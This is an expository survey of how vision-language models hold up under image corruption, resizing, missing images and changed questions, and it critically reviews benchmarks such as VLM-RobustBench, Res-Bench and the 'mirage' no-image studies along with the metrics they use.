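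People who use an open model through a hosting company may not know which version they are getting. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of ten VLMs, notes that a host may offer one model under one name at several levels of quantisation, so it fixed both the host and the number format for the whole study. Moonshot AI, which makes the open model Kimi K2.6, released a tool for checking whether other companies run the model properly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives reference scores for the company's own service, including 91.0 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. A host that scores far lower has probably set up the model wrongly.

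### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models, and states that the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

The earliest bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of these requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour after a routine load balancing change. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Another bug occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, and a few people who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

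The remaining bug involved number formats. Claude calculated next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler for Google's TPU processors moved some of the operations to float32 to save time. The two sets of operations sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, and the best token could drop out of consideration. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024, but removed it when rewriting the code in late August 2025. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

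Unlike the flips between processors, this error made answers systematically worse, because dropping the best token hurts an answer far more often than it helps. Yet Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting. The company says this was partly because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. The numerical bug was also hard to reproduce, since the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic switched to an exact method, moved some operations to float32 and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. It doesn't say whether questions about images were affected more or less than others.

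Complaints alone don't show where such a fault lies. Anthropic investigated another wave of them in April 2026, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces that wave to three changes in the company's programming tool, Claude Code, and related products. This time the systems that run the models were working normally.

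## Which ordinary changes to an image do the most damage?

Changes that move or scramble an image's fine detail do the most damage to the vision-language models tested so far, usually much more than changes to brightness or compression. Researchers call a change to an image a corruption if nobody optimised it to fool the model. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and some of the largest reported drops in performance may come from changes that removed or altered the correct answer.

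### What 133 settings did to nine models

The broadest test is VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues. It includes 49 kinds of image change, 42 applied at low, medium and high severity and seven, such as flipping the image or converting it to grey, applied only once, for a total of 133 settings. It covers 11 open models, nine in the main comparison and two versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering. The models answer 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests whether a model can see what is in a picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests professional-level knowledge and reasoning.

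Most settings did little harm. At low severity on MMBench, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and change lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The table shows each model family's average drop in MMBench accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the more harmful changes at high severity.

| Change at high severity | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Upsample", scale 6 | 28.6 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
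| Elastic distortion (local stretching, as if on rubber) | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Shot noise (the grain of a photo taken in low light) | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Shrinking to 15% of the original size | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Glass blur (as if seen through frosted glass) | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Heavy JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 20, lowered scores by only 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. The worst setting lowered scores by 29.4 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 26.3 for the 4-billion-parameter one.

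How bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how much a model's score will drop. Glass blur at its lowest severity lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by 1.6. (The appendix gives 4.0 for the Qwen models alone, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.6, but even 4.0 is about half of 8.1.) Stronger glass blur did less harm, lowering scores by about 5.7 points at the highest severity. Glass blur usually works by swapping neighbouring pixels and smoothing the result. The appendix lists only the amount of smoothing as a setting, so the stronger versions may smooth away some of the scrambling.

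Saxena and colleagues also found that a stronger version of a change did less harm than a weaker one in 30% of the series on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Chance probably explains a good part of both figures, because a difference of one question is enough to count and many of the drops are close to zero.

### What "upsample" does

The "upsample" setting caused the largest drop on MMBench for all nine models, up to 33.9 points for Molmo2-8B. The name suggests enlarging the picture, which shouldn't remove anything. The appendix lists scale factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 and the note "interpolation" (filling in new pixels from their neighbours). It doesn't specify the interpolation method, or whether the software then cropped the enlarged picture or shrank it back.

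Cropping would change what the result means. A picture enlarged six times in each direction and cropped to its original frame shows only 1/36 of the scene, and a model can't name a dog that has been cropped out. Shrinking a picture to 15% of its width and height discards about 98% of the pixels but lowered scores by only 5 to 10 points, so it is hard to see how the side effects of enlargement alone could lower them by 30. The paper's formal definition also suggests cropping, because every change returns an image of the same height and width, although this may just be loose notation.

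Cropping is only an inference, which the evaluation code would confirm or rule out. If the software didn't crop, the result for enlarged images is alarming, because websites and phones often enlarge pictures. Until someone checks the code, the safer figure to headline is the drop of about 25 points from elastic distortion.

### Is an upside-down or inverted picture a fair test?

A vertical flip, which swaps top and bottom, lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points. Of the 42 high-severity corruptions, only upsampling, elastic distortion and zoom blur did more harm on average. Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, lowered scores by 10.1 points, mirroring the image left to right by 6.9, and converting it to grey by 3.2. The drops were smaller on MMMU-Pro, at 4.2 points for the vertical flip and 1.4 for the colour inversion.

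Saxena and colleagues used the same questions and answer key for every altered image. This is fair for identifying an animal, since an upside-down giraffe is still a giraffe, but it can penalise correct answers about colour or left and right. A red car is cyan in a negative, so a model that answers "cyan" is marked wrong for describing the picture correctly, and a mirror image swaps left and right. Image style is the MMBench category with the largest average loss over all settings, at 5.3 points. Some of those errors may also be reasonable, because a heavily altered photo may no longer look like a photo.

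The flips are also a poor imitation of real accidents. Scanning a page sideways or upside down rotates it by 90 or 180 degrees, but a vertical flip also mirrors the page, so the text stays mirrored however you rotate it. The rotations in VLM-RobustBench stop at 30 degrees, so the benchmark doesn't include sideways scans.

The 10.3 points therefore include both real failures and correct answers about a changed picture, in unknown proportions. A fairer test would drop or relabel every question whose answer depends on orientation or colour, add 90- and 180-degree rotations, and test people on the same images. The model's errors matter less on images that people also struggle with.

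### Measuring a drop against what the image is worth

A drop of ten points means different things on different tests, because models can answer some questions without looking. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every model with the images removed. The resulting score is the no-image baseline, and the visual gain (VG) is the accuracy that the image adds to it:

VG = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy with no image

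The relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of this gain that a change destroys:

RCE = accuracy drop ÷ VG × 100%

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with the image and 42.0% without it, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The upsample setting lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, to 60.0%. That drop was a third of its original accuracy, but its relative corruption error, the share of the visual gain lost, was 63% (30.2 ÷ 48.2).

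On MMMU-Pro, the same model's largest drop was only 9.0 points, but that was 79% of its 11.4-point visual gain. Averaged over the nine models, the visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A model that gains little from the image can lose little when the image gets worse, so its small drops can be mistaken for robustness.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro and lost 7.4 points under elastic distortion, an error of 104%. Saxena and colleagues call such corruptions "truly adversarial" because the model did worse than with no image. But the 0.3-point difference is fewer than two questions out of 532, and the standard error of an accuracy score on that many questions is about two points. The same model's average error over all 133 settings was −6.8%, so corrupted images slightly raised its score,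 which is more likely to be noise than a real benefit.

Reasoning at length didn't make the Qwen models more robust on MMMU-Pro. The two reasoning versions started higher than the ordinary ones, at 43.5% and 50.0% compared with 31.5% and 35.2%. But they lost up to 19.1 and 23.1 points, while the ordinary versions lost at most 7.4 and 9.0. Perhaps the reasoning versions rely more on the image, so degrading it harms them more. Testing that would require a no-image baseline for the reasoning versions.

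### When the answer survives but its support weakens

Accuracy measures only which option a model picks. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, also looked at how the model spreads its probability over the options. They tested 13 VLMs on Bench-C, which has 849 multiple-choice questions, 19 corruptions and five severities. They chose the questions from a pool of 4,000, favouring those on which the answers of three small VLMs wavered most as the image got worse. Bench-C is therefore good at exposing differences between models, but its failure rates are higher than in ordinary use.

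The reliability score has two ingredients. The first is the mismatch between confidence and correctness:

C = |r − p|

where p is the probability of the model's top option, and r is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second is the entropy of the probabilities, divided by its maximum:

S = −Σ pₖ log pₖ ÷ log K

for K options. S is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives every option the same probability. If ΔC and ΔS are the changes from the clean image to the corrupted one, the Robustness Alignment Score is

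RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ · [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ · [−ΔC]₊

where [x]₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is positive when the model's confidence fits its correctness better than before, and negative when it fits worse. There is an extra penalty if the fit gets worse while the model becomes more certain, and another if the fit improves while it becomes less certain.

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to the correct option on the clean image and 50% on a blurred one, with the rest spread evenly over three other options. Its accuracy is unchanged, but C rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the score is −0.3. Suppose instead it assigns 40% to a wrong option on the clean image and 85% on the blurred one, with the rest again spread evenly. Accuracy is still unchanged, but C rises by 0.45 and S falls by about 0.54, so the score is −0.45 − 0.45 × 0.54, or about −0.69.

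Sui and colleagues report that mild corruption can raise accuracy while weakening the support for the model's answers. Any such gains must be limited to particular settings, because all 13 models lost accuracy on average across settings, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. Accuracy can rise despite new errors because answers flip both ways, as they do in compressed models. A correct answer became wrong in 12.0% of cases and a wrong answer became correct in 4.8%, so a setting where corrections outnumber new errors can hide real losses.

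For five of the models, the score was negative on questions they had got right and positive on questions they had got wrong, in every combination of corruption and severity. This pattern is close to inevitable, because corrupting the image can't improve a correct answer or make a wrong one worse. Sui and colleagues also interpret the gains as instability rather than real correction.

The hidden damage is small. When an answer stayed correct, C rose by only 0.019 on average, or about two percentage points of confidence. When each group's average score is weighted by the group's size, answers that stayed right or stayed wrong account for about a fifth of the total loss, and answers that switched account for the rest. Ranking the models by this score instead of by accuracy drop moves no model more than two places. The score is most useful for a system that acts on a model's confidence, for example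 by sending doubtful cases to a person.

### Smaller pictures

Software often shrinks an image before a model receives it. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 1,200 questions about large, sharp images, discarding those that two strong models could both answer without the picture. They shrank each image to 12 sizes, from 1,344 pixels on the longer side down to 112. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of their eight models, all from 2024 or 2025.

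| Model | 112 pixels | 336 pixels | 672 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0 | 51.7 | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 49.8 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 | 50.4 | 57.5 | 59.9 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 40.3 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 33.3 | 37.9 | 39.1 | 40.4 |

Most of the loss from shrinking an image occurs below about 600 pixels, and the amount lost depends heavily on the task. On the fitted trend lines, going from the smallest image size to the largest adds about 46 points for reading text in images but only about 2 for recognising the general content of a scene.

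Res-Bench measures instability by adding up the absolute changes in accuracy from each image size to the next. Qwen2.5-VL has the worst total, 29.9 points, which Res-Bench presents as a lack of robustness. But 23.7 of those points are the difference between its scores at the smallest and largest sizes. The measure therefore gives a worse score to a model that makes good use of sharper images, and a better one to mPLUG-Owl3, which gains little from them. The real fluctuations are smaller. Qwen2.5-VL scored 60.7% at 1,008 pixels, 58.6% at 1,120 and 60.9% at 1,232.

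A larger image gives the model both more detail and more image tokens, and Li and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Adding blank borders to 224-pixel images, which adds tokens but no detail, changed accuracy by about one point at most from a baseline of 44.5%. Enlarging the same images with software that guesses the missing detail added about 3 points, and the real 448-pixel images scored 8.7 points higher. Lost detail therefore explains most of the damage in this test, though the one-pixel resizing tests of Lin and colleagues showed that the number of tokens can still matter at the margin.

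Training on images of mixed sizes helped less than the paper suggests. It raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 48.6% to 50.8%, but the total fluctuation fell only from 22.4 to 22.0 points.

### Why do these changes hurt?

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the patch grid explains why glass blur and elastic distortion do more damage than darkening. The vision encoder has learned what its patches usually look like, and these two distortions rearrange the pixels inside a patch into patterns unlike those in its training data. Darkening a patch leaves its pattern intact. This explanation would fit the results, but they didn't test it.

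*Response Wide Shut?*, by Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), has some indirect evidence from older models. The researchers cut photographs into squares and shuffled them, which destroys the outlines of objects but keeps the texture inside each square. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at naming objects fell by only 1.6 points, from 68.1%. When they kept the outlines and removed the texture, colour and background, it fell by 14.9 points. So this model seems to recognise objects largely from the information in small areas, which glass blur scrambles. But naming an object is an easy case, because the object's position hardly matters. Shifting the same distortion by half a patch and checking whether the damage changes could test the patch explanation directly.

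Chandhok and colleagues also tested where in the model the damage appears. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors and compared clean images with noisy, blurred or snowy ones. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy fell by 6.0 points at the output of the vision encoder, 6.5 after the connector and 2.8 in the written answers. Much of the damage therefore occurs before the image reaches the language model. The drop was smaller in the written answers partly because they were less accurate to begin with.

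Saxena and colleagues propose that models do worse on flipped images because people take and publish nearly all photographs the right way up, so training data contains few upside-down scenes. They recommend training on flipped and distorted images, but they didn't train a model that way. Such an experiment would also have to account for questions whose answers change when the image is flipped.

### The same question in another form

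The image can also stay the same while the question changes form, such as when someone speaks it instead of typing it. *Said Aloud, Read Different*, a 2026 Interspeech paper by Basel Mousi and colleagues, is about such differences, which its subtitle calls "cross-modal instability". A model that understands both forms should give the same answer to each. If it doesn't, the cause could be in recognising the speech, combining it with the image, or the wording, since people rephrase a question when they read it aloud. Giving the model a typed transcript of the spoken version would help identify the cause.

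The language of a typed question can change a model's answers too. In *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to pick the one true statement out of three for each of 1,000 images, once in English and once in Arabic. It was right 949 times in English and 904 times in Arabic. On 52 images only the English answer was right, and on 7 only the Arabic one. The team had tuned its prompts on English questions alone, and at least one error came from a mistranslated statement, so the gap isn't due to the model alone.

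The competition ranks entries by "contrastive instability". Of the images on which a system judges at least one of the three statements correctly, this is the share on which it gets at least one wrong. An official baseline, a smaller model, accepted the true statement 94% of the time in English but got all three right only 68% of the time, because it also accepted plausible false ones. Scoring only the true statements would have missed those errors.

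Models do far worse in some languages. In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues collected 7,500 questions and answers in 15 African languages, as both text and speech, and found that models had near-zero accuracy on open-ended questions about images in those languages.

In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave models the same content as text and as an image of that text. Image resolution, text colour and the number of image tokens all affected the answers, even when the model had read the words correctly. A test that only checks whether a model can read blurry text would miss those errors.

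## What if the model is hardly using the image?

If a model answers from the question alone, perturbing the image can't change its answers, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every perturbation budget. Probably no VLM in use ignores images completely, but many answer a good share of benchmark questions without needing the image, and those answers keep the score higher when the image is degraded.

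Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right from the wording alone and 24 more by using the image. Model B gets 40 right from the wording alone and 50 more by using the image. An attack then makes half of each model's image-based answers wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the wording alone | 60 | 40 |
| Right only with the image (visual gain) | 24 | 50 |
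| Clean accuracy | 84% | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | 72% | 65% |
| Share of the clean score kept | 86% | 72% |
| Share of the visual gain lost | 50% | 50% |

Model A looks more robust by both of the usual measures, yet the attack did equal damage to what each model got from the image. If T is the number of text-based answers, V the visual gain and q the share of V that the attack destroys, the model keeps

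1 − q · V ÷ (T + V)

of its score. The less the image contributes, the closer this is to 1.

The example assumes that the attack doesn't change answers the model can get from the question alone. That is reasonable for blur or a weak transfer attack, but not for a strong white-box attack. The image tokens still feed into the language model, so an optimiser can use them to change even those answers. The ensemble attack of Malik and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on VQAv2 to zero, including on any questions it could have answered without the image. Text-based answers therefore inflate scores most under ordinary corruptions and weak attacks.

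### When the answer should change and doesn't

An adversarial perturbation benchmark penalises a model for changing its answer when the correct answer has stayed the same. Excessive invariance is the opposite failure, in which the correct answer changes and the model's answer doesn't. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined the two side by side for image classifiers. Let D(x) be the classifier's answer for image x and o(x) the correct answer, for example according to a person. For an altered image x*:

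- too sensitive: o(x*) = o(x), but D(x*) ≠ D(x)
- too invariant: o(x*) ≠ o(x), but D(x*) = D(x)

To find cases of excessive invariance, they built a classifier that they could run backwards. It turned each photograph into a long list of numbers, used 1,000 of them to choose among 1,000 classes, and left the rest unused. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but received the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The classifier wasn't unusually inaccurate. Its error rate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's 30.4%. A gradient-based search found the same weakness in ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards.

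Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a classifier for extracting enough information to predict the label, but not for using the rest of what distinguishes one class from another.

Defences against small perturbations can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist such perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked classifiers that were mathematically guaranteed not to change their answer for any perturbation within a small budget. They made changes within that budget that altered the class according to human labellers. The classifiers kept their original answers, as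 guaranteed, and were therefore wrong. These experiments used image classifiers. A VLM has another way to be invariant to the image, because it can often get the answer from the question.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* applies a similar argument to VLM training. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly

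I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the answer to a type of question is "grey" 90% of the time and "red" otherwise, and the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then costs 0.33 per answer, compared with 0.69 if the two colours were equally common. When answers are predictable, training barely distinguishes a model that uses the image from one that doesn't.

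### Describing pictures that aren't there

Asadi and colleagues found that models usually describe missing images with confidence. They sent models 200 questions in 20 categories, such as reading a licence plate or interpreting a chest X-ray, without an image. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. Asked to read a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number, BYR 3342. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with textbook detail.

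The wording around the question strongly affected the results. When the prompt included an instruction to base every statement on the visual evidence, as evaluators' prompts often do, most models described missing images 90% to 100% of the time. In the companies' own apps, the models noticed the missing image more often, except when the message included the line "Number of attachments: 1".

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching an image. Across the five kinds combined, the replies named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal findings. The prompt said that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which invites this error. But an app may send much the same message when an image upload fails.

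Answering without an image doesn't mean ignoring an image that is there. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* gave ten open VLMs blank or mismatched images and counted how often they answered as if the image supported the question. The worst was Idefics3-8B, at 88%. Yet Idefics3 was also the model that lost most in the instability experiments of Wong and colleagues, so its answers clearly depend on the pixels when it has a picture. (The automated judge overcounted compared with human labels, so the true rates are probably lower.)

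Normal training can make this behaviour worse. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with their correct images, its rate of unsupported answers rose from 45% to 96%. They attribute this to training data that never contains a missing or mismatched image, so the model never learns what to do with one and answers about the picture that usually accompanies such a question. Larger models do somewhat better. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had a rate of 28%, compared with 45% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

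### How much of the score survives without images?

Asadi and colleagues then ran four leading 2025 models on six well-known benchmarks, with and without the images. They define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. The score averaged 70% to 80% across the models and ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks. It was highest on the medical benchmarks.

This ratio understates how much a model uses the images if the test is easy to guess. A model that scores 97% on yes-or-no questions and 50% without the images has a mirage score of 52%, although 50% is what guessing would score. Guessing explains less of the result on some of the six benchmarks. On the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 47.9% right without images and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49.6%, whereas guessing among four options would score 25%.

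When the image was missing, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested if the prompt told it so and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when deliberately guessing. The guessing prompt also asked for a reason, so the drop may have more than one cause. Either way, a no-image baseline depends on the prompt, and the usual "take a guess" version may be too low. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two of the tests, which suggests that it had learned something about them in training.

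Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

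The comparison with radiologists is less fair than it sounds, because the radiologists hadn't practised on 100,000 questions written in the same way. The small model learned how this benchmark's questions relate to their answers, which is useless in a clinic. But the result does show that a top score on ReXVQA is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

### Cleaning the benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Evaluators run every model under comparison without images, discard each question that any of them got right, and compare the models with images on the rest. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark and discard the questions it answers correctly. Asadi and colleagues skipped that step and still discarded about three quarters of each benchmark. The table gives accuracy with images, in percent, before and after cleaning.

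| Benchmark (questions before and after) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (1,730 → 428) | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, medicine (2,000 → 514) | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA, microscopy (1,042 → 240) | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM after the benchmarks are cleaned. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that text-based answers had inflated the original rankings. But the cleaned scores differ by only one and two points on a few hundred questions, so chance could explain both swaps.

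Cleaning keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, the models answered 67% to 73% of questions correctly, so they must have used the images. On the cleaned MicroVQA, they answered 15% to 23% correctly, while random choice among five options would score 20%. Scores can fall below chance because a model that kept giving its text-based answer would score zero.

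B-Clean also throws out good questions. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would discard them all. This share grows with the number of models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* applied the rule to five models and flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, compared with the 70% expected from random guessing. The actual figure can be lower because models sometimes declined or returned nothing. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned scores only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

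### Hiding and swapping objects

Removing the whole image is a crude test, because a model may use the general scene and miss the detail that the question is about. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested open VLMs for this, mainly with POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects.

Lan and colleagues randomly deleted image tokens before passing the rest to the language model. With 75% of the tokens gone, accuracy fell by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. But the encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the surviving tokens may have described the missing parts too. The researchers therefore also blacked out 75% of the picture itself, and accuracy fell from 94–98% to 76–81%.

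They consider that a small loss for such severe damage, but it is larger as a share of visual gain, the accuracy a model gains from seeing the image. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 97% with the full picture, 78% with three quarters of it blacked out and 50% with no picture, so it lost 40% of its visual gain. Some of the remaining accuracy may also be because a quarter of a photograph can be enough to recognise an object such as a bus.

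The more precise experiments used only questions where the object was present and the right answer was "yes". Lan and colleagues blacked out either the object's exact outline or the whole rectangle around it. In a third version, they used Gemini 3 to replace the object in the photograph with something unrelated, which made the right answer "no". The table shows the percentage of questions to which each model still answered "yes".

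| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

A "yes" to a blacked-out object isn't clearly wrong. A black patch shaped like a baseball glove at the end of a player's arm is good evidence of a glove, and people would probably answer "yes" too. The swapped pictures are a better test. On those, 27% to 63% of answers were still "yes", although some may be correct if the photograph contained a second, unedited object of the same kind. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 84% of the time when a box hid the object but only 34% when something else was visibly in its place. It seems to infer hidden objects from the scene and to drop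 the inference most of the time when the picture contradicts it.

Yes-or-no answers also hide how close the model came to changing its mind. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin:

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If p(yes) falls from 0.98 to 0.60 and "no" takes the rest, the margin shrinks from 3.9 to 0.4 while the answer stays "yes". In their results the margins shrank whenever they altered the object, so the models did respond to it. But the margins mostly stayed positive and higher than with no image, which again suggests the models were using the surrounding scene.

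Adding "unknown" as a third option helped little when there was no image. Six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it about 80% of the time when the image was mostly random noise, so those two can express doubt about a bad image but not about a missing one.

### Why do the two sets of results disagree?

Asadi and colleagues found that models keep most of their score without images, but Lan and colleagues found that accuracy on POPE without images was near chance, at 50% to 57%. The results differ mostly because some questions contain more clues to the answer than others. "Is there a fork in the image?" contains almost none, while a long medical case history with five possible diagnoses can contain many.

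Results from one model on two benchmarks support this. Without images, Qwen3-VL-8B does no better than chance on POPE but keeps about two thirds of its score on MMMU-Pro, where Saxena and colleagues found that it gained little from the images.

How much newer models rely on the image also depends on the benchmark. *CueClash* (2026) has 600 questions about how objects are arranged in three dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's current models, scored 85.7% with the image and 50.3% from the text alone. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.7% and 46.5%, so both models clearly need the image for this task.

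*CueClash* also tested Opus 5.5 without the image. The model scored 86.3% when the prompt gave pixel measurements instead, about the same as with the image, and 95.5% when it gave the objects' true ground coordinates. The image was therefore about as useful to Opus 5.5 as a list of pixel measurements. Comparing scores with and without the image would show a substantial gain from the image but would not reveal this.

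A visual gain of zero can also occur either because the task is too hard or because the model can answer without the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three open models on 13 tasks with and without images. Removing the images lowered scores by up to 60 points on some tasks but barely changed them on three. On one of those three, every model scored 0% with and without images because the task was too hard. In a separate multiple-choice test with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without any images, apparently by using the position of the correct option.

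The wording of a question can decide whether a model needs the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It based three on the original question and wrote the fourth from the image alone. All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3% on the original questions and 42.0% on these, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%.

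Those drops don't prove that the models had been relying on the original wording, because the new questions were also harder. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the generated answers to the fourth kind, which suggests that Gemini found them hard too. The no-image test is better evidence. Even on the original questions, six open models scored only 1% to 9% without images, compared with 40% to 69% with them.

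That is far below the 45% to 50% that the larger models reached on MMMU-Pro without images. Stronger models know more, which probably explains part of the gap, and the format of the questions may explain more of it. Singla and colleagues didn't run the no-image test on commercial models, so those models might be able to answer many of the same questions without the images.

### Two ways to answer without looking

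Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that unsupported answers have two causes. Sometimes the model answers from patterns in the text (a textual bias), and at other times it builds something like an internal picture that nobody supplied (a spurious image) and answers from that. If they are right, rewriting questions to remove clues would fix only the textual biases.

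They looked for signs of this inside Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B using probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from a model's internal vectors. They asked each question with and without its image. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the answer mirage-like. If the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer it gave with the image genuine. They paraphrased each question four times and paired each mirage-like answer with a genuine one about the same image, so that the probes couldn't predict the label from the topic.

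A linear probe on the vectors from the run with the image predicted the label with up to 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the answers did worse, though by only about one point on one benchmark. A different type of probe, which used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, reached 97%, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the label came from comparing the same two runs.

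The labels are the weak point because a model can give the same answer with and without the image when the image confirmed a good guess. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), which tested medical VLMs on progressively worse images, similarly argues that a model may still be using what remains of the picture if it keeps answering after its accuracy has broken down.

The evidence for two causes comes from the Prior Harnessing Index, which measures how much the question text helps:

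PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | empty prompt)

It averaged 1.20 for Ovis on MMMU-Pro, so the question text typically more than tripled the probability of the right answer. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, it averaged −0.41, so the text lowered that probability by about a third. Yet models still gave mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD, and the text seems an unlikely source of them. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis. To test it, they would have to alter the internal vectors and see whether the answers change.

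### Are the benchmarks to blame?

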